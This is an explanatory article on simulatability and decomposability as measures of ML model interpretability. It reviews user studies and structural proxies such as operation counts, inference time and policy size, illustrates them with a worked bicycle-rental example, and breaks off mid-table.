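# Simulatability and decomposability as proxies for human interpretability, and how surveys measure them

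## What simulatability and decomposability mean

A machine-learning model is a procedure, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output, such as the details of a loan application into a risk score. A model's interpretability is how well a given group of people can understand it. Researchers can't measure this directly from the model, so they use proxies, and the two best-known are simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable to the extent that a person, given an input and either the model or an explanation of it, can work out the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable to the extent that a person can understand what each of its parts (inputs, parameters, intermediate calculations) means.

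People mostly ask for interpretability when accuracy scores don't cover everything they want from a system. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) traced this demand to goals that nobody can write down in full. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and lenders have no complete formula for fair treatment, so they follow the system's reasoning and check it instead. But understandability has no unit of measurement. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, many researchers simply declared some class of models interpretable and optimised within it, a standard the two summed up as "you'll know it when you see it".

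Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, described interpretability as a latent property, one that nobody can set or measure directly. A designer can change the number of inputs, the complexity of the model, the visibility of its internals or the screen that displays it. A researcher can observe whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice or catch its mistakes. Interpretability is the presumed link between these design choices and people's behavior, but the link may not be simple. In the same group's apartment-price experiments, a change helped people predict the model's output but did not help them use the model better. Interpretability also depends on the person, since a regulator who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs something different from a data scientist looking for a bug. *Learning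 a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) uses the term proxy of human interpretability, or PHI, for a measurable stand-in for interpretability, and treats simulatability and decomposability as two established PHIs.

### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines simulatability and decomposability as two of three kinds of transparency, which it takes to mean some understanding of how a model works. A model is simulatable in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. Lipton took this to mean that the person can start with the input and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges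 to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep networks.

A small invented example shows how the senses come apart. Suppose a bicycle-hire company predicts how many bikes one station will rent out in a day from the temperature in degrees Celsius, whether it rains (1 or 0) and whether it is a weekend (1 or 0). One model is a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

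rentals = 40 + 3 × temperature − 25 × rain + 10 × weekend

The other is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The first question is whether it rains. If it does, the tree predicts 70 when the temperature is above 15 degrees and 40 otherwise. If it stays dry, the tree predicts 120 on a weekend and 95 on a weekday.

In a simulation question, a person is given a particular day, such as a wet Tuesday at 20 degrees, and has to work out the model's prediction. With the formula, they calculate 40 + 60 − 25 = 75. With the tree, they answer two questions and reach 70. In a decomposability question, the person has to explain one part of the model. For example, the 3 in the formula means three extra rentals for each extra degree, and the 40 in the tree is the prediction for a cold, wet day.

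If a company anonymised its data by renaming the inputs x1, x2 and x3, people could still answer the simulation questions. The sum would still be 75, and a person who checked that x2 is 1 and x1 is above 15 would still arrive at 70. But they could no longer answer the decomposability questions, because they wouldn't know what three extra rentals per unit of x1 means, or what kind of day ends at 40. Lipton likewise concluded that some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features are not decomposable, because decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret individually.

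The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* measured decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. A person can answer such a question about x1 without knowing what x1 is, so the test can miss a loss of decomposability caused by variables the reader doesn't understand. Meaningful variable names don't guarantee a correct interpretation either. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Someone who reads the weight as the effect of the vaccine has given it an intuitive meaning, but quite possibly the wrong one.

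People also understand formulas and trees in different ways. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, points out that in a linear model the same change in input produces the same change in output everywhere, so anyone who learns the effect of one extra degree on one day knows it for every other day. This isn't true of the bicycle tree, where temperature matters only when it rains, and then only if it crosses 15 degrees. To understand the tree, a person starts with how it sorts days into groups and then looks up the number for each group. Räz concludes that interpretability takes different forms in different models and comes in degrees, and that trees are interpretable only while they are small.

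Lipton noticed that "small" is ambiguous, because working through a model could mean reading all of it or computing one output. These take about the same work for a linear formula, since every prediction uses every weight. For a tree, the gap between them grows quickly with depth. The bicycle tree contains three questions, and the prediction for any one day uses two of them. A full tree twenty levels deep contains over a million questions, but any one prediction uses only twenty. A person could run that larger tree by hand in a few minutes without knowing what it does in general.

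Lipton therefore refused to call any family of models inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree, a long enough rule list or a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He granted that what counts as reasonable time is subjective, but held that human capacity is limited enough to keep the disagreement within bounds. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a rule that depends only on which side of the line y = x a point falls, which can be stated in words as one comparison. A decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Every path through the tree can be traced, but in that paper's assessment the resulting mass of if-then rules informs a person no better than the weights of a neural network.

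### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Lipton contrasted understanding the model itself with post-hoc interpretability, where the model stays opaque and something produced after training accounts for its outputs, such as a sentence in plain language, a map of the pixels that most influenced a classification, or a list of similar past cases. This approach lets people keep an accurate opaque model, but the explanation may not reflect how the model works. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones, deliberately or not. If the bicycle company replaced its formula with a large neural network and attached the note "rain lowered today's forecast", the note might be true and useful, but a reader could not recompute the forecast from it.

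Simulatability has since come to mean either carrying out a model's calculation or predicting its output. Lipton's definition requires a person to carry out the calculation using the model's parameters. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, by whatever means. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses the term for predicting outputs with the help of explanations. By this standard, a neural network with good explanations can qualify even though nobody could step through its arithmetic. A person can also predict outputs through luck or common sense. For example, anyone who knows that rain puts people off cycling will guess roughly right about many models of bicycle use without understanding any of them.

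Prediction has nonetheless become the usual test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes it as the more common way to turn interpretability into a task, but considers its theoretical basis perhaps less clear than that of the alternative, which checks how accurate the user's mental picture of the model is.

### Levels of evaluation and layers of measurement

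Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher examines the diagnoses. A human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, which allows lay participants, larger numbers and lower costs. A functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal quantity, such as the number of inputs a model uses.

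This last kind takes little time or money, but Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once someone has validated the model class or the quantity, for example in experiments with people. They allowed that it may also suit methods not yet ready for a human study, and cases where such a study would be unethical. A researcher whose new method yields smaller trees has therefore shown a gain in interpretability only if someone has already shown that the people in question understand smaller trees better.

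Papers often blur three kinds of measure that apply at each of these levels. Structural measures are computed from the model alone, such as its size, operation count or running time. Performance on test questions is how often, how closely or how quickly people get the answers right. Perceived interpretability is what people report when they rate a model or choose between two. For the bicycle tree, the number of questions it contains, three, is a structural measure. The share of people who correctly answer 70 for the wet Tuesday measures performance, and the share who call the tree clearer than the formula measures perceived interpretability.

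None of these guarantees another. Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded level mixes performance with perception, since its possible experiments include both predicting an output and picking the better of two explanations. Hase and Bansal collected both kinds of data and found no sign that users' ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped.

### Forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and simulation gain

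In forward simulation, a person is given an input and predicts the model's output, as in the wet-Tuesday question. In counterfactual simulation, the person is also told the output for the original input, and predicts the output after a change to that input. For example, someone told that the formula gives 75 for the wet Tuesday might be asked what it would give if the day were dry. They need only the rain weight to get the answer, 100, so the task relies on knowledge of one part of the model. In the tree, the same change sends the day down the other branch, to 95, and knowing the original output of 70 doesn't help.

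Doshi-Velez and Kim had framed the counterfactual task as finding which changes to the input would produce a desired output. That version has many right answers. For example, the formula's output would rise from 75 to 100 if the rain stopped, if the temperature rose by a little over eight degrees, or if the temperature rose by less and the day were a weekend. Hase and Bansal switched to predicting the output on an edited input because this was easier to run at scale than asking people for creative responses.

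Raw accuracy on either task says little about an explanation, since people guess well without one. The remedy is to subtract:

simulation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hase and Bansal report this difference for several explanation methods, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction to show which features drove it. When the model classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year, participants predicted its output correctly about 71% of the time before seeing any explanation. LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 points either side. But when the model classified film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only about one point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

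The subtraction measures understanding only if participants can't score well without it. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees the explanation for a case can often copy the answer from it. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and, for forward simulation, tested people on another. They also balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that participants could not score well by guessing the true answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same difference but tests a trained program instead of a person.

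### Simulatable by type

Nine years after Doshi-Velez and Kim set their condition, researchers still call a model simulatable and decomposable because of the family it belongs to. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) says, following Lipton, that a biologist should be able to carry out a model's computations for one example in reasonable time, and that each part should have a clear meaning. It then states that decision trees satisfy both criteria. In the paper's system, a language model writes the tree's questions, such as how much of the base G occurs between positions 20 and 49, so that a shallow tree can capture patterns that would otherwise need a deep one.

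They checked the simplicity of these questions with Halstead metrics, which score a piece of code by its operators and operands. The median volume score was 15.5 when the instructions demanded simple, intuitive features and 19.7 when they did not. These metrics measure the code's structure, and the main text reports no test in which a biologist tried to predict anything. Such a test would be useful because some of the questions concern the stacking energy of base pairs along a stretch of DNA. A path of two or three questions may then involve dozens of small calculations within the nodes, which would offset the work saved by limiting depth.

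Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compare sixteen methods on 216 datasets and assign each method a main dimension of interpretability. They assign simulatability to decision trees and to symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, and decomposability to linear models. They assign algorithmic transparency to naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour methods, using the term to mean an open path from input to output, whereas Lipton had applied it to training. They say that they relied on structural proxies and did not try to quantify interpretability itself because there is no accepted metric. They cap the depth of their trees with human limits in mind, but they label each method before any model is fitted, so linear regression counts as decomposable whether its columns are temperature and rain or x1 and x2.

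*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) treats the user more carefully. It defines interpretability relative to a specified audience and derives formal constraints from assumptions about that audience. Its example audience has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited capacity for computation, so a rule with a thousand conditions is not interpretable to them even if every condition is clear. These limits are premises, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that other premises would yield another theory. Researchers would have to study biologists or loan applicants to find out which premises fit them.

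## Model size and operation counts, tested against people who run models by hand

To test whether a structural measure, such as a model's size or operation count, tracks what people can do, researchers can give people models of different sizes, ask them to work out the outputs by hand, and compare their times and mistakes. Two teams published experiments of this kind in 2019. Both found that people took longer with bigger models, but the effect on accuracy was much less clear.

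### Counting the operations in one prediction

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) compared decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The neural networks had one hidden layer of three nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes the result (or zero, if negative) to a final weighted sum. Running one of these networks by hand therefore takes four weighted sums, compared with one for a logistic regression.

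The team wanted a number that would predict how hard a model is to run by hand, whatever its type. They proposed the runtime operation count, the number of arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular input. They measured it by rewriting a standard library's prediction code in plain Python and logging every operation as it ran.

The same model can take different numbers of operations on different inputs. In the paper's example tree, the input a = −80, b = 200 reaches its answer after five questions and takes 17 operations, 6 arithmetic and 11 Boolean. The input a = −64, b = 115 goes through ten questions and takes 32 operations, 11 arithmetic and 21 Boolean. For each question, the computer performs three operations. It fetches a value, checks whether the path has ended, and compares the value with a threshold. These steps account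 for 15 of the 17 operations and 30 of the 32. The remaining two in each case are presumably the check at the end of the path and reading off the answer.

By the same arithmetic, one prediction from a full tree twenty levels deep takes only 62 operations, so the count doesn't reflect the size of the model a person would have to read. It also weights a comparison the same as a multiplication, though few people would find the two equally hard to do in their heads. Friedler and colleagues called the count a crude approximation of what people do, and set out to test whether it was good enough.

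Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person saw one model of each type, in random order. For each model, they worked out the yes-or-no output for a given input, then the output after a small change to that input. The researchers called the second task "what if" local explainability, which is a form of counterfactual simulation. They gave the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer can simulate the model to check that the court's software calculated the score correctly, and can ask "what if" to find out whether a client of another race would have received a different score.

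Participants ran the trees from flow charts and the logistic regressions from worksheets with blanks to fill in. On each worksheet, they multiplied across each line, added down the column and pasted the total into a formula for a search engine to evaluate. For the neural networks, they used the same worksheet for every node, with a page for each layer. Friedler and colleagues warned that their results therefore depend on the displays as well as the models, and a better worksheet might have changed the scores.

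The data were synthetic, with inputs given names such as a, b and c, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject. Half the correct answers were "yes", so random guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question and 25% of the time on both. The analysis covered the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
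|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did better with trees than with logistic regression or neural networks on both the simulation and "what if" questions. The gap between logistic regression and neural networks was clear on the "what if" question but could have been due to chance on the simulation question. Participants' "what if" answers about neural networks were statistically indistinguishable from guesses.

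These percentages overstate how many people could run each model, because guessers are right half the time. If everyone who could not run a model flipped a coin, a score of 77% would mean that about 54% of people could run the tree, since half of the remaining 46% would be right by luck. The same calculation gives about 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. These figures are rough because participants also make mistakes, but they suggest that a good part of the sample could not reliably run even the tree.

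People did best with the trees because they only had to follow one path through each tree, even though the choice of data did not favour trees. In three of the four data sets, the true rule was a slanted boundary that depended on all the inputs at once. A logistic regression can express this boundary directly, while a tree can only approximate it in steps. The test did not measure whether people could recognise the slanted boundary from the tree.

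### Where the operation count works and where it fails

Before collecting the data, Friedler and colleagues registered their predictions that people would take longer and get fewer answers right as the operation count rose.

As predicted, participants took longer as the operation count rose, most clearly on the simulation question. The neural networks took noticeably longer than the other models, sometimes more than 30 minutes. Friedler and colleagues suspected that participants kept going only because they feared losing their payment, and concluded that people short of time could not simulate these networks at all.

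The prediction about accuracy held clearly only for trees, where people made more mistakes as the path grew longer. There was no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the neural networks, perhaps partly because their operation counts covered a narrower range. Friedler and colleagues also suggested that some participants never understood the worksheets, in which case their errors would have little to do with the number of lines.

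This weakens the paper's more general claim that accuracy falls as operations increase. The neural networks had the highest counts and the lowest accuracy, but their counts did not overlap with those of the logistic regressions, so any difference in accuracy between the two could come from the number of operations or from something else about neural networks. A researcher who uses the count to compare a tree with a network relies on a relationship that the experiment showed only among trees.

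The same problem makes it unclear whether people failed on the largest neural networks because of the number of operations or because of the type of model. Participants were consistently unable to answer both questions about these networks, and Friedler and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with any model above about 100 operations. But they showed participants no other type of model with that many operations, partly because a large enough tree would not have fitted on the screen.

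### Length, new concepts and repetition

An operation count adds up every kind of work, so a designer can't use it to decide which kind to cut. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* by keeping to one type of model and changing one property at a time. Some earlier researchers had reported that people find longer models harder to simulate, while others had found larger models easier to understand.

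Lage and colleagues used decision sets, which are collections of separate if-then rules, to describe the tastes or medical needs of imaginary aliens. In the recipe version, a participant might see that an alien is laughing and that it is the weekend, look up which food groups the rules recommend, and name a suitable food. In the clinical version, the inputs were symptoms and the outputs were classes of drugs. The logic was identical in both versions. Because the rules were about aliens, participants could not rely on what they knew about cooking or medicine.

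The team varied three kinds of complexity in separate experiments. For size, they used 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. For new concepts, which they called cognitive chunks, they used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that could recur in the rules. They either named and defined each combination separately or wrote it out in full wherever a rule needed it. For repetition, they varied how many times the conditions that applied to the alien appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5.

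They recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments. Participants in every experiment answered three types of question. In simulation questions, they predicted the model's recommendation. In verification questions, they judged whether a suggested recommendation agreed with the rules. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one of the alien's features would turn the suggestion from right to wrong, or the reverse.

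A regression then estimated how many seconds each extra unit of complexity added to a correct answer:

| One more... | Clinical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| term in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| repetition of a relevant condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

New concepts had by far the largest effect. Going from one to five of them added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both versions. According to the paper's table, the effects of extra rules and extra terms were significant only in the clinical version after correction for the number of tests, though the estimates for the recipe version were in the same direction. Repetition had no significant effect in either version.

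People who build decision sets can penalise complexity during training, accepting a slightly less accurate model in return for a simpler one. This ranking helps them decide which kinds of complexity to penalise. Lage and colleagues noted that researchers had concentrated on reducing the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition. Participants in their study would have gained more from shorter rule sets with fewer new concepts.

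People were about 13 seconds faster in the clinical version, and 8 seconds faster in the recipe version, when the rules spelled out each combination in full instead of using named concepts. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to help, because a definition that a reader learns once and then recognises by name should reduce the load on memory, just as CIAFBI is easier to remember as CIA and FBI. They suggested that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or that people may prefer to work through one long line instead of two short ones.

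The names were also new to the participants, whereas a doctor who knows what "hypertensive" means doesn't have to look it up. Lage and colleagues recommended testing whether the result holds with familiar concepts and with concepts that recur more often. Until someone does, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve both proxies at once, because named intermediate concepts are the kind of part that makes a model decomposable, and here they made simulation slower.

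### Why accuracy barely moved

None of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attributed this to their instructions, which told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people given harder rules slowed down until they were sure of the answer. In pilot studies with time pressure, people had preferred to guess.

The selection of participants probably contributed too. Before the experiment, everyone had to answer a set of practice questions correctly, and those who failed got a second set. More than half failed again, and only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis. People who have just shown that they can handle such rules are less likely to do worse as the rules get more complex. Friedler and colleagues, by contrast, kept 93% of their participants, including some who may never have understood the task.

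Participants made significantly more errors on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions in five of the six experiments. In the clinical experiment on size, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question. Counterfactual questions also took longer, by 14 to 21 seconds in five of the six experiments.

Friedler and colleagues had found the opposite. Their participants answered the "what if" question much faster than the simulation question, and the researchers concluded that people were reasoning about the change instead of running the whole model again. But the two experiments set up the task differently. Friedler's participants had just run the same model on nearly the same input, and for the worksheets they still had their earlier answers in front of them, so they could correct one line and add up again. Lage's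 participants got a new alien with each question, so they had no earlier working to reuse and had to judge the suggestion both before and after the change. The difficulty of a counterfactual question therefore depends a great deal on what the person has already worked out.

### When time and accuracy disagree

A person who finds a model hard to run can take longer or make more mistakes, and the experimenter's instructions and payments influence which. If Lage and colleagues had given everyone 20 seconds per question, the same rule sets might well have produced similar times and falling accuracy. So if either time or accuracy stays flat as models get more complex, that is weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter, unless the other stays flat too.

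In Friedler's comparison of logistic regressions with neural networks, the result depends on whether simulatability is measured by accuracy alone or also by time. People answered the simulation question correctly 64% of the time with logistic regressions and 60% with neural networks, a difference that could be due to chance, so by accuracy the two are equally simulatable. But people took noticeably longer with the neural networks, and Lipton's definition requires that a person finish in reasonable time. By that standard, the logistic regressions are easier to simulate.

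Response time can also mislead on its own. People who give up and guess answer quickly, so a model that everyone gives up on could have a short average time. Lage and colleagues therefore timed only correct answers, which works well when accuracy is roughly constant, as it was across their levels of complexity. When accuracy differs, the comparison is unfair. If 90% of people can run one model and 40% can run another, the average time for the harder model comes only from the people who were best at it.

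One measure that follows from Lipton's definition is the share of people who give the right answer within a set time. Suppose 90% of people eventually get the right answer with either of two rule sets, but most need 25 seconds for one and 50 seconds for the other. A lawyer preparing an appeal could use either, but a nurse with 30 seconds to check a recommendation could use only the faster one. The time limit has to come from the job people will use the model for, and it can change which model counts as simulatable.

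Lage and colleagues also asked participants to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. The ratings mostly followed the response times, and people rated questions as harder when there were more rules, output terms or new concepts. Asking people might therefore replace timing them, but Lage and colleagues were cautious about this. Their participants earned a fixed $3, so a slow question reduced their hourly pay, and they may have rated it as difficult for that reason.

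### Running a driving policy by hand

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It learns a policy, a rule that gives its next action in each situation. Simulating a policy means working out that action by hand. A safety engineer might want to do this for a self-driving car.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a type of decision tree for tasks that require exact numbers, such as a car's acceleration. Each path through the tree therefore ends in a small formula. In a version that lands a simulated spacecraft, for example, one path checks whether the left leg is touching the ground, how fast the craft is moving sideways and how fast it is rotating. It then sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. A person who simulates this tree has to answer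 yes-or-no questions and then do some arithmetic.

An online survey tested driving policies on 34 people. Each participant worked with a tree, a neural network and a paragraph that stated the tree's rules in words. For each format, they calculated the policy's output in three situations. Each output consisted of an acceleration and a lane change, so the maximum score per format was six.

People were more accurate with the tree than with the neural network. They were also much faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures. If this holds in larger samples, the advantage comes from the rules, not from drawing them as a diagram.

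Paleja and colleagues also expected people to improve with practice, and to improve more with the tree, but people were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt. They suggested that people grew tired, or that the first situation was easier because it had fewer cars. They had expected a picture of the traffic to help, but it made no significant difference. However, the picture and the type of road varied between participants, so each combination had only eight or nine people if they were divided evenly, and a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

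This study adds evidence that people can run a tree more easily than a neural network, but it provides less evidence about the effect of size. Paleja and colleagues describe the network in the survey only as a multi-layer perceptron, the standard type with one or more hidden layers. They had trained such networks with 46, 862 and 71,426 parameters for one of the roads in the survey. Comparing a tree with the smallest network would mostly test the effect of model type, while comparing it with the largest would also test the effect of size.

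Elsewhere, the paper varies the number of endpoints in its trees and the number of inputs in each formula, and describes the bigger versions as less interpretable. The survey did not vary either number, and the paper acknowledges in its limitations that their relationship to interpretability is unclear.

### Replacing people with seconds and bytes

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, proposed measuring interpretability without human participants. User studies are expensive, and a research group that trains thousands of policies can't recruit people for each one. They instead measured inference time, which is how long a computer takes to produce one action, and policy size, which is how many bytes the policy takes up as a program.

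Kohler and colleagues matched inference time and policy size to Lipton's two readings of simulatability. They used inference time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. They criticised earlier work on tree policies for measuring interpretability by the number of nodes, because a person who traces one decision never looks at most of the nodes.

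Neither quantity means much if the researcher measures the policy as it normally runs. Software libraries carry out hundreds of multiplications as a single array operation, and may send them to a graphics processor, so a large network can run almost as fast as a small one. A person working by hand has to do each multiplication separately. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as plain Python code with every operation spelled out in sequence.

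One of their examples is a policy for Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Before unfolding, the policy is one instruction to predict an action, and the calculation is hidden inside it. After unfolding, the program computes a score for each of three actions from the car's position p and velocity v, and chooses the action with the highest score:

score 0 = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

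score 1 = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

score 2 = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car takes action 2. To work this out, a person must do six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons. Unfolding makes these steps explicit, so that the computer's running time depends on how many there are.

To see whether unfolding was necessary, they measured policies with and without it. Policies of the same type received almost identical values before unfolding, however many parameters they had, but the values varied with size afterward.

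Kohler and colleagues applied the method to policies they had trained to imitate neural-network experts. They used linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums of several inputs) and small neural networks. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 16 nodes. Repeated training across simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games produced roughly 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for the simple control tasks.

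Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by inference time, but a neural network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. Because the two measures ranked the policies differently, Kohler and colleagues continued to report both.

No type of policy offered the best balance between interpretability and performance in every task. On either measure, the best balance came from a neural network in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing task, and from a tree in the Atari game Pong. In Lunar Lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without performing worse, and in Pong only policies below a certain complexity solved the game. None of the policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input values. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how long a good policy would take to run.

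### Does the agreement with user studies hold up?

Kohler and colleagues state that their method leads to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but they recruited no participants to check this. They instead cite earlier publications as evidence that people find decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations, and that people find trees of some sizes more interpretable than others.

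The agreement is weaker than it sounds. Inference time ranks trees as more interpretable than neural networks, as the cited studies do. Size can reverse that ranking, and Kohler and colleagues count this as a success too, because Lipton had argued that a compact network might be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. But Lipton's claim was an argument, not a finding from a user study. If a measure can succeed by matching either the studies or Lipton's argument, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the method.

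The case for unfolding is also partly circular. Kohler and colleagues reject measurements on ordinary policies partly because they make large and small trees look alike, which contradicts the user studies. They chose unfolding partly because it removes this contradiction, so they can't count its consistency with those studies as independent confirmation. They also offer a check that compares two computer measurements and involves no people. Neural networks that scored as more interpretable were also much faster to verify formally, meaning that software could prove more quickly that the policy never takes a given action in a given range of situations.

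Experiments by others partly support the method. The operation count used by Friedler and colleagues is similar to inference time on unfolded code, since both reflect how many steps a computer takes to reach one output. Their participants took longer as the count rose, which suggests that inference time may be a fair guide to how long people need. It is a poorer guide to whether people get the answer right, because accuracy followed the count only for trees. Trees also came out ahead of neural networks in the survey by Paleja and colleagues.

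There is less evidence for size in bytes. Lage's participants slowed down as rule sets grew longer, but they were faster when the rules repeated a combination of conditions in full than when they named it and defined it once. When a combination recurs often enough, writing it out each time takes more bytes, so the version that slowed people down would score better on size. A byte count also goes up when a programmer prints a weight to more decimal places or uses a longer variable name, and neither necessarily makes a policy harder to follow. A more basic problem is that size is meant to stand for how well people understand a whole model after reading it, and none of the experiments described so far tested that, since they all asked people to compute outputs.

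To validate either measure, researchers would have to give people a range of policies with known inference times and sizes, and check whether those numbers predict how people perform. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, ran a human study using a task they credit to Kohler and colleagues. Thirty people trained in reinforcement learning saw a decision tree and situations from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, and worked out which action the tree would choose. Each person did this four times and then rated their trust in the tree.

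This can't settle the question because everyone saw the same tree, with nothing to compare it to. Qian and Zhao planned to measure accuracy, response time and trust. Their paper concludes that the method preserves human comprehensibility and trust, but its main text gives no figures for any of the three measures.

Qian and Zhao's tree also has the same problem as the bicycle tree with renamed inputs. Its inputs are 16 numbers with no stated meaning, which a neural network produced by compressing the game's images. In one worked example, a reader checks that feature 12 is below 14,173.283, feature 4 is below 2,304.729 and feature 2 is below 6,694.608, and arrives at action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow these steps, but they learn nothing about the game's ghosts or pellets by doing so. Qian and Zhao acknowledge the missing meaning as a limitation.

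The tree can also differ from the agent it is supposed to explain. It imitates a neural-network policy, and participants scored a point for matching the tree rather than the policy. In Road Runner, another Atari game, one such tree chose the same action as the original policy only 54.7% of the time, so a person who simulated that tree perfectly would still mispredict the original agent in almost half of all situations.

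*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same two tasks, action inference and trust rating, with trees and regressions trained on every situation the original agent encountered. A simulation score can also mislead in the other direction. One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout, so anyone who noticed this could predict it perfectly without looking at the tree.

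## Evidence on understanding a model through its parts

Researchers can test simulatability by asking people to run a model by hand and comparing their answers with the model's output. The bicycle formula predicts 75 rentals for a wet Tuesday at 20 degrees, so any other answer is wrong. Decomposability has no equivalent correct answer. If a participant explains that the 3 in the formula means "people like cycling in the sun", researchers may disagree about whether that counts as understanding the weight. Asking people whether a part makes sense to them only measures perceived interpretability.

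Researchers have therefore built tasks, mostly small prediction problems, that a person should be able to do only if the part means something to them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a part of a network as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't. The person doesn't have to put the meaning into words. The 2020 formula survey similarly asked right-or-wrong questions about how a formula behaves as one variable changes.

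### Reading the curves of an additive model

A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a linear formula with a curve and adds up the results:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In the bicycle company's version, the temperature curve might climb until 28 degrees and then fall, because few people want to cycle in a heatwave. A reader can study each curve separately, since the effect of temperature doesn't depend on whether it rains.

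Additive models are a standard example of decomposability. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) presents them that way, and Billa and colleagues classify both additive methods in their comparison under decomposability. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls interpreting them "straightforward" and notes that the plotted curves describe the model's calculation exactly. So if people misunderstand the model after seeing the curves, the reason can't be that the curves misrepresent it.

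Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested such charts on eleven data scientists who built models at a large technology company. Each participant received US census records from 1994, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and charts from one of two tools. Six saw the curves of an additive model. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs, applied to a different model.

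The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about problems they ran into at work, and they built six of these problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as an engineer might when filling in missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the age chart.

| Problem | Noticed by (out of 11) |
|---|---|
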